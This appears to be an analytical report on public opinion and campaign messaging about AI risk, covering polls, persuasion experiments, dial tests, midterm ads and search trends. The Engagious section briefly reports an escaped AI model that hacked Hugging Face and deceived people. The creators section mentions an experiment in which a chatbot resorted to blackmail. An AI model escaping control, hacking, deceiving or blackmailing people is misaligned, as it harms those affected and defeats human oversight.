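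Writing a personal story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy views was much less consistent. Compared with reading the expert's story, it raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with irrelevant writing, it raised support for science funding by 0.10, which was not significant. The subject may explain the gap, since satellites are less politically divisive, but Ashkinaze and colleagues also switched from two policy questions to seven more sensitive ones.

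The satellite result is encouraging for people who want to warn about catastrophe. Few participants had probably lived through such an attack, and many knew little about the subject, yet the danger came to feel close and their policy views changed. This weakens the argument that people can only engage with harms they already know. It also suggests why the phrase "your income" failed to make the story about AI and the economy feel personal in the Florida experiment. Every reader saw the same phrase, whereas the writing system used facts about each person's life.

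People have much more to write about when they imagine a satellite failure than when they imagine everyone dying, because they would survive the failure and have to cope with a lost signal or a missed delivery. A campaign could instead ask people to imagine the months before everyone dies, when an AI system that nobody can switch off starts to interfere with their bank, their employer and their children's school.

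## How political and cultural groups respond

Democrats and Republicans give similar answers to most poll questions about making AI safe. When the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Nearly equal shares (84% and 83%) said companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it.

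Republicans and Democrats differed more over security. Export controls to keep AI software and hardware from America's adversaries had the widest party gap in the survey, with support from 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to support national-security tests for the most capable models (65% to 56%). Democrats were more likely to support safety standards led by the government instead of companies (67% to 61%) and coordination with allies (55% to 49%).

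The institute is a little too confident in calling party differences "negligible." With 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans in the sample, the 95% interval for the gap between the parties is about 0 to 10 points on the off-switch and about 4 to 18 points on export controls.

The off switch was also easy to support because voters only had to agree or disagree with a statement, without choosing between an off switch and something else they might want, such as faster progress. Between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with each of three statements of this kind. Support was lower in questions about particular kinds of oversight.

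### Eight questions about oversight

Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Voters chose between two approaches in five of the questions and supported or opposed a single proposal in the other three.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
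| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

The institute treats these as eight framings of one subject, but they offer different proposals, as its data center questions do, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point range. The format made little difference where the proposals were most alike. A formal review received 68% support when voters compared it with a light-touch approach and 65% when they considered it alone.

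The two questions about testing are the most useful for a campaign. Republicans supported mandatory safety testing more than national-security testing, by 72% to 65%, though a campaign might expect the reverse. Democratic support dropped more, from 72% for safety testing to 56% for national-security testing, so the security framing opened a nine-point gap between the parties without raising Republican support.

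### Contradictory results on age

Voters differed much more by age than by party. In the same survey, 41% of people aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over, a gap of 32 points. The gap was 18 points between women and men and 9 points between Democrats and Republicans.

Other polls have found that young people are more worried about AI than older people. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). An NBC News poll reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026) found that voters aged 18 to 34 were among those with the most negative views of AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen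 from 30% to 20% in a year.

Young people may have stronger feelings in both directions. In May, YouGov (2026) found them more likely than older Americans to believe that AI would create economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on. Asking people whether they are more excited or more concerned hides this, because someone who is both may pick the middle. A third of the youngest voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute were neutral or unsure, compared with 15% of the oldest.

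The alternative that a poll question offers also matters. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development of AI and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and those under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose careful development. A month later, Fox News asked only whether the use of AI was moving too fast, and this time the oldest voters were more likely to say yes. Perhaps the mention of China drew some older voters away from caution.

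The samples also differ. The AI Policy Institute recruited volunteers from online panels, while AP-NORC drew its sample at random from a panel designed to represent the population. A campaign would be unwise to conclude from one poll that young people can't be persuaded, or that they don't need to be.

### When a politician takes a side

Polls show what voters think before politicians have fought over an issue. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what would happen if politicians took sides on AI. Their preregistered experiment had 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy and ended on November 4, 2024, the day before the US presidential election.

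A control group of about 3,300 people read no statement. Everyone else read one of three statements by an invented politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined both.

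The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

| Outcome | Control group | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene on AI and automation | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | not charted here | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant effect |

An increase of 6.7 points in demand for action is large for a short political text, but support for particular policies didn't follow the same pattern. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The clearest difference was over a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement were more likely to want than readers of the optimistic one. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later,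 they no longer found differences in policy views between the groups.

The paper concludes that politicizing AI makes people less willing to mobilize. This holds for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to a campaign's warning, had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that the statements reduced polarization, by which they mean that fewer participants chose an optimistic or pessimistic petition over a balanced one. This doesn't measure the distance between political parties. Better evidence on that question comes from a separate analysis, which found no significant difference in how people of different political ideologies, or in different countries, responded to the statements.

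A more basic limit of the experiment is that the politician was fictional, so participants could not react to someone they already admired or detested. If half of the American participants had read the pessimistic statement under Donald Trump's name and half under Bernie Sanders's, their politics might have mattered a great deal.

Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign one of the petitions, which were real, but only around 3% did so on the petition website. Some may have lost interest by the time the link appeared at the end of the survey, but stated willingness still predicted actual signing very poorly. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one.

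### Whether the parties moved apart in 2026

Local elected officials in the US have disagreed along party lines about regulating AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the figures had risen to 84% and 68%, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials from both parties expected much the same harms and disagreed mainly about what to do, which suggests that the two parties can believe the same warning and still disagree about the remedy.

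Among the public, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. By June 2025 the parties were nearly even, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats feeling this way.

Democrats have since become warier than Republicans. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a 1-point gap in 2024. Democrats have also become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively, as Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February. Both changes followed Trump's return to the White House, and people tend to trust the government less when the other party runs it.

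Several polls from September and October 2026 suggest the gap has widened further. They include YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters; and a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in Chinese by 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) ("US voters worry about AI threat; nearly 60% say Trump and Congress are not taking it seriously").

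| Source | Date (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | May 9–11 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| YouGov | July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| YouGov | September 18–21 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
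| Ortutay and Sanders | September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| 商傳媒 | early October | The government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% |

The gap between the parties on whether AI was moving too fast grew from 5 points at the start of June to 12 in July and about 25 in late September, mostly because fewer Republicans said that it was. The seven-point change from June to July could be chance, since its margin of error would be about 9 points if each YouGov poll included about 450 people from each party. The September gap is too wide to be chance, but it comes from a different pollster with a different kind of sample. The parties probably moved apart over the summer and fall, but by an uncertain amount.

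The gap between the parties varied widely across the other September questions. The parties were only 7 points apart on putting safety before innovation but 24 points apart on calling the risks "very serious." Republicans seem to share Democrats' preference for safety but not their level of alarm. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of the president's handling of AI policy, though 42% of Republicans were unsure.

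Hatz and colleagues note research suggesting that people tend to adopt the views of their party's leaders on polarized issues. Republican voters now have a clear cue from Trump, who in September called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*. His remark might explain some of the gap in late September, but not the one in July.

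Voters don't yet clearly favor either party on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that Republicans had a small lead on handling AI in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A campaign still has a chance to recruit supporters from both parties, but that chance may shrink if it lets one party's politicians speak for it.

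### Dial tests with liberals and conservatives

Dial tests are designed to show which sentences in a warning put off one political side or the other, something polls reveal little about. As participants turn their dials, a computer plots each group's average as a line alongside the script. If the conservatives' line drops during a sentence about human extinction, the moderator can ask them why.

This method is useful for editing a script but measures persuasion poorly. The groups are also small. Suppose eight liberals and eight conservatives each use a 100-point dial, and individual settings within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 20 × √(2 / 8) = 10 points, so their lines would have to be about 20 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation.

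The research firm Engagious ran dial tests on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its script began with problems people already know, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risk and ended with proposals for regulation.

The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a plain account of how the escaped OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others, and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no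 longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

The account of the incident may well have worked better, but the sessions can't establish that. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds:

- It dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber," which users of AI did not believe about themselves, and said instead that AI is "dehumanizing."
- It openly admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction and Hollywood.

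Any of these changes could have made the August audience more receptive. Admitting that a claim sounds far-fetched, for example, may stop listeners from raising the objection themselves. News about AI in the weeks between the rounds, or differences in who attended, could also have contributed. Engagious had no control group and published neither dial scores nor the number of participants, so outsiders can't judge how large the "sizable" effect was.

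A campaign may not need to convince people of catastrophic risk to win support for AI policies. In the July sessions, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government risk tests, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch." If support was already high, making catastrophe seem more plausible could not have raised it much. It might still have increased salience by making people care more, but a dial does not measure that.

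Conservatives were more receptive to specific rules than to "more regulation," because they distrusted bureaucracy. The polls showed a similar pattern. Republicans were 5 points behind Democrats in June in preferring mandatory AI standards to no regulation, but 19 points behind in October in supporting stricter regulation in general. Some of that difference may come from changes in opinion over the four months between the polls. Still, asking for "a safety test before release" is unlikely to do worse with conservatives than asking for "regulation," and it tells everyone else more about the proposal. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly, so a campaign may need to explain to them who would check compliance.

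### The objection about China

Conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals about China, and some of the men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not. This concern divides Republicans from each other as well as from Democrats. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that 54% of Trump voters outside his MAGA movement wanted AI to be safe and well regulated even if China developed it faster. Trump voters within the movement split 42% to 42% between safety and beating China.

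People can take the danger of AI seriously and still put competition with China first. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet the public was split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. For someone who holds both views, a more frightening account of extinction doesn't address the concern about falling behind.

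An international agreement might win conservative support. Most of the worried conservative men in the Engagious groups supported a binding one, but only 49% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey backed coordinating with allies on AI standards. The two results are compatible, because an agreement with allies would not restrain China. A campaign that wants conservatives to support a treaty should probably say early that the treaty would bind China too.

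### Who delivers the warning

Surveys make it doubtful that a general distrust of AI executives explains how conservatives responded in the July sessions. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, according to Axios, and Gallup found them the political group with the most trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Conservatives may dislike these three men in particular, find it odd that someone would warn of a deadly product while selling it, or doubt the danger no matter who describes it.

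Scientists could deliver the message instead, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that trust in them to keep the public's interests in mind also differed between Democrats and Republicans, although AI itself was not a polarized issue in the United States. Trust in the speaker may also matter less than campaigners assume. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues on AI and the environment, citing a scientist instead of a news article made almost no difference to the message's effect.

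A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the incident. Researchers would write one warning and randomly assign participants to read one of four versions: one that quotes an AI executive, one that describes the escaped model, one that does both and one that does neither. If conservatives responded to the incident whether or not an executive was quoted, the incident would matter more than the speaker. The experiment would also show whether quoting an executive weakens the message. With several hundred conservatives and several hundred liberals reading each version, the researchers could detect a large difference between the groups but would miss a small one.

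### Minority, religious and rural audiences

National polls are a weak guide to smaller groups. The June sample in AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) included 185 Black and 55 Hispanic respondents, which gives margins of error of about 7 and 13 points, before allowing for weighting. If 60% of Hispanic respondents supported a rule, the true figure could easily be 50% or 70%. The January Fox News poll found white voters more likely than nonwhite voters to say that the use of AI was moving too fast, but "nonwhite" combines groups whose views on this may differ widely.

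Religion may make some difference. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned about AI than others, although being spiritual is not the same as belonging to a church. In the Engagious groups, the message that AI is "dehumanizing" did slightly better with liberals. It might still appeal to religious conservatives, but the firm sorted participants by politics and gender, not faith, so a campaign aimed at churches would need to test the message there.

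It's risky to assign each audience a single theme. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders he was most worried about losing work to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. One interview can't represent rural voters, but this one suggests that a message about jobs might leave Theusch just as worried and inactive unless it also gave him something to do.

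### Preferences in seven countries

Most research on AI messages comes from the United States and Europe, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, they asked participants to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally.

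Safety mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. They also preferred government over firms and international over national rules, but those gaps were only about a quarter as large.

The results varied by country:

- The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it was not statistically significant (P = 0.072).
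- Chinese, German, British and American participants preferred government control. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.
- People in five countries preferred international rules. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, with Chinese participants preferring national rules and Americans having no clear preference.

Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices or to whether people thought AI needed regulation. That fits the small party gaps in American polls, but the analysis combined seven countries where "left" and "right" mean different things, so a divide in one country could disappear in the average. By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), an earlier German study, analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people and concluded that support for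 legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment. It measured alignment by the party people intended to vote for, which may capture loyalties that a left-right scale misses.

People's perception of AI's risks mattered more than their ideology. Those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. A warning that made AI seem riskier might therefore increase support for safety rules, but these links are correlations, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not test such a warning. Their participants read a balanced description of AI's benefits and risks in work, policing or war before choosing. The experiments on jobs messages also show that raising worry does not reliably change policy views.

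The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and education, but people who join online survey panels in India or South Africa are probably more urban and better connected than most people there. With that caveat, the results suggest that campaigners should not simply translate an American message. A demand for a strong government regulator fits public opinion better in Britain than in Brazil, where people were slightly more willing to leave AI to the companies. An appeal for a global agreement might be more popular in India or South Africa than in the two countries that most need to sign it.

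## Evidence from campaigns, public talks and search data

Votes, video views and web searches show what people do when no researcher is questioning them. They are closer to action than survey answers, but their causes are harder to identify. Campaigners choose where to advertise and audiences choose what to attend, so the people who see or hear a message usually differ from those who don't.

### The $4 million advertising test

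On October 29, 2026, five days before the midterm elections, news broke that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together would spend $4 million on ads about AI in four competitive House districts. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, called the campaign one of a few key tests of how far anxiety about AI would sway voters. The ads attacked Republicans Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. All four had voted in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

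Tomorrow Together chose to attack the incumbents for blocking rules on AI, rather than warn about any one harm, after commissioning polls from Workbench Strategy. Voters in the four districts were more concerned about efforts to block state rules than about data center controversies, which was surprising given how unpopular data centers had become. They also trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. National polls disagreed on the broader question of which party would handle AI better.

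Curi describes no method for measuring the ads' effect, such as comparison districts or a follow-up survey. Van Orden lost to Rebecca Cooke by more than six points, according to The Badger Project's *Cooke flips western Wisconsin House seat on 3rd attempt* (2026). But Democrats did well almost everywhere. They flipped more than 40 House seats, according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026), and many of those seats changed hands without any help from Tomorrow Together.

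Even four wins out of four would have been weak evidence. If the swing to the Democrats varied between similar districts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average swing in four districts would have a standard error of 4 / √4 = 2 points. To stand out from ordinary variation, the ads would have to add about 4 points to the Democratic margin, which few political ads do.

Voters in these districts also heard campaign messages about many other issues. Cooke campaigned on unions, the Affordable Care Act and Medicare, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Rebecca Cooke wins election to U.S. House* (2026). In Arizona, a Spanish-language ad attacked Ciscomani over the cost of living, according to House Majority PAC's mid-October announcement, *HMP Launches New Ads*. Spending and reservations for ads in House general elections totaled more than $1.6 billion, according to Bullis (2026),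 in *The 10 most expensive House races of the 2026 midterm elections*, and Tomorrow Together accounted for a quarter of one percent of that total.

The group could have afforded a real test, in which it sent its ads to randomly chosen households by mail or streaming service and then surveyed both those households and the ones it had left out.

### What candidates chose to talk about

Other campaigns spent far more on related messages. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor with ads about what it calls tech accountability. It found such ads from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns, and cites estimates of about $60 million in spending.

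The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, said data centers were pushing up people's bills. Other ads tied Republicans to technology billionaires who had donated to them or gained from their tax cuts. Less common themes included protecting children, insurers using AI to deny health coverage, and the dangers of AI itself.

The count can't support a comparison between messages about bills and messages about jobs or catastrophe. Tech Oversight searched for phrases such as "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," but its published list does not include "AI," "jobs" or "extinction." The search could easily have missed an ad that said AI was coming for people's jobs but used none of the listed phrases. It could just as easily have missed Republican ads about beating China.

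Tech Oversight argues that campaigns poll and test their messages before paying to air them, so it is "profound and decisive" that more than a hundred reached the same conclusion. The argument has some merit, since a campaign that wastes its advertising budget may lose. But Democratic campaigns share consultants and polling, and they copy each other, so these were not 125 independent tests. The group also notes that the message appeared in every toss-up race for governor and 86% of toss-up Senate races. Close races attract the most advertising on every subject, so a popular theme would probably appear in most of them whether or not it won votes.

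### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily in the midterms to influence AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Their most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

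Bores lost even though his side was better funded. His loss does not show that voters rejected the AI safety message, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. Since the leading candidates agreed on the issue, voters had to choose between them on other grounds.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race: $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname may have helped, but in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those backed by the network that wants stronger rules. A national swing against Republicans would produce that pattern whatever the candidates thought about AI.

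The ballot measures held the same night are better evidence of how people feel about AI infrastructure, because voters were deciding on data centers and not on a party. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. Places that hold such votes tend to have organized opponents already, so the result may not apply to the rest of the country. We also can't tell from it whether people were persuaded by electricity bills, water, noise or dislike of AI.

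Some of the industry's strategists seem to have concluded that the public was against them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how far public opinion had soured. The networks may also have avoided contested races because winning safe seats makes a committee look successful. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network with a similar strategy, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A claim that a message about AI "won" is therefore hard to assess without knowing how many of the races were competitive.

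### Conversations with voters

Canvassers hear people's responses in their own words, which election results don't show. One canvasser for a candidate with an AI safety agenda found many voters willing to discuss the idea that people could lose control of AI, that its makers don't understand how it works and that companies are racing each other. The canvasser had expected voters to call AI a bubble or a mere word predictor. The canvasser did not ask anyone to agree that extinction was a bigger worry than unemployment, and thought that talk of everyone dying soon would only discourage people.

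A skeptic replied that when voters worry about losing control, they might be thinking of how employers, governments and large companies already use AI in ways that ordinary people can't influence, rather than of an AI that disobeys its makers. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to polls that ask about losing control of AI. Canvassers could check by asking "What do you picture happening?" and writing down the answer.

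Another participant in the same discussion found that people mostly ask whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world. They took the question about jobs more seriously, which fits the surveys that rank worries. But these are recollections by people who care about the subject, and they leave out everyone who didn't open the door. They are more useful for finding ambiguous phrases than for estimating how many voters a phrase would persuade.

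### Training online creators

AI safety groups have also begun paying and training people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for about a dozen experienced creators that ended with an event in Berkeley, California. At least 60% of their content during the program had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, whose audience is about 70% women, mostly covers AI through work and jobs.

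The speakers advised the fellows to drop technical language. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade Research, told them that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. Ladish had practiced on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that "I think we might all die" made them want to hear more. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the ranking tests. But a startling remark can hold someone's attention without changing their beliefs, and Ladish did not describe checking the strangers' views afterward.

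Campaigns can reach more people through channels that already have an audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. But views don't measure agreement. Hank Green, whose show it is, told the newspaper he leaned toward the view that it is "silly to think AI would kill us."

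Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said that a video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail did poorly at first, then reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. The new title probably helped, but YouTube may also have started recommending the video for other reasons, and no copy kept the old title for comparison. Showing each title to randomly chosen viewers would reveal whether the new one drew more clicks, but the people who clicked might still come away no more worried than before.

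### The talk at Harvard

Surveying an audience before and after a talk at least measures beliefs. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions. Kestin and Soares reported the survey results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

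Both surveys asked people how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one (40–60%) to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

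People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. The overall pattern makes sense, because newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. However, the question about familiarity appeared only in the second survey, and an hour with Soares may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

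Before the talk, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise. Afterward 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of voters had agreed with the same statement.

The audience was self-selected, and its starting beliefs were unusual. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. More importantly for a campaign, people who choose to attend a talk on why AI could kill everyone are probably more open to the argument than people who would never go. The 12-point rise among newcomers therefore applies to people curious enough to attend, who are a very different group from those a leaflet through the door would reach.

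Forty people also dropped out after the first set of questions, and some may have left because the talk failed to convince them. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the average rise among all 129 people who took the first survey would be 6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points. The 40 dropouts would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise completely, which seems unlikely.

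Dropout is therefore a smaller problem than the lack of a control group. Far more people moved up than down, too many for chance to explain, but some may have felt they ought to report a change after a talk they had just applauded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that the answers were anonymous. For a fairer test, the organizers could allocate tickets by lottery, survey everyone who applied, and compare winners with losers a month later, when the pressure had faded. This test would still cover only people who wanted a ticket.

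### Searches for suicide, extinction and regulation

Google searches reflect a much wider public. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to compare worldwide searches for "AI extinction," "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained low overall. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news of three deaths: a Belgian man in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in October 2024 and 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. The August 2025 peak mattered most to their argument because searches for "AI regulation" rose with it, after years near zero.

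They conclude that stories of this kind can make the public want rules in a way that warnings of extinction have not. But the effect of the theme is hard to separate from the effect of the news event. Raine's death involved a named victim, a grieving family, a lawsuit against a famous company and heavy press coverage, while the extinction statement was one sentence with a list of signatures. Suppose the suicide story appeared in 2,000 articles and prompted 20,000 searches, while the statement appeared in 500 articles and prompted 5,000. Each would have prompted ten searches per article, so the amount of coverage would explain the whole difference in searches.

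A better test, using their own charts, counts against their claim that the theme of suicide makes people look up regulation. By their account, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, so they did not rise after the earlier deaths in Belgium and Florida. Something besides the theme must have mattered that month. Raine's parents had gone to court, and state attorneys general were pressing AI companies about chatbots around the same time, so people may have searched for regulation because regulators were in the news.

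Searches for "AI extinction" also rose that August. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this as a side effect of the interest in suicide, but they date the extinction peak to mid-August and the prominent suicide stories to the end of the month. A general surge of interest in AI, perhaps after OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, could have raised all three.

Google Trends also gives relative numbers. It sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so one tall peak can make a smaller but steady line look close to zero. Results also depend on the phrase chosen. Someone frightened by the extinction statement might type "will AI kill us" and not be counted under "AI extinction." A person who looks up "AI regulation" may be a student writing an essay or a lobbyist. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and only illustrative, and recommend tracking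 donations and membership instead.

### The surge of attention in September 2026

In September 2026, resignations and warnings from people inside the AI industry drew wide attention to the possibility that AI could kill everyone. The search data had ended a year earlier, so they can't show whether this surge was larger than the one after Raine's death. But the attention counts against the idea that people are psychologically unable to engage with extinction. It also fits the argument about news events, because a resignation, like the Raine case, involves a named person, a conflict with a powerful company and a recent event.

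Even with this attention, the public did not agree on what to do. The September polls showed that people were still split over slowing AI down if China might pull ahead.

Tomorrow Together also did not campaign on extinction risk, despite the surge. It had new polling in late October and still chose to attack votes against state regulation. It may have judged that the extinction message would be less effective, or it may simply have chosen votes because an incumbent's vote is easier to put in an attack ad than a forecast is.

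Extending the search comparison to the end of 2026 would take little work and would be informative. If searches for "AI regulation" rose in September 2026 as they did in August 2025, then a teenager's suicide and a warning of human extinction would have had the same effect on those searches, and the size of the story would look more important than its theme. If searches for "AI regulation" stayed flat while searches for "AI extinction" rose sharply, Trippenbach and colleagues would have a much stronger case than they had in 2025.

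## How simplified messages are distorted

Far more people heard about the AI warnings of September 2026 than could have read them. One of them, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was 3,800 words long, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). A warning can change in three ways before it reaches the public. People who retell it may drop some details and add others. Opponents may give it a dismissive name, such as "hoax." The demand attached to it may also change, so that a campaign for safety tests ends with an age limit for chatbots.

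### What people lose and add when they retell a warning

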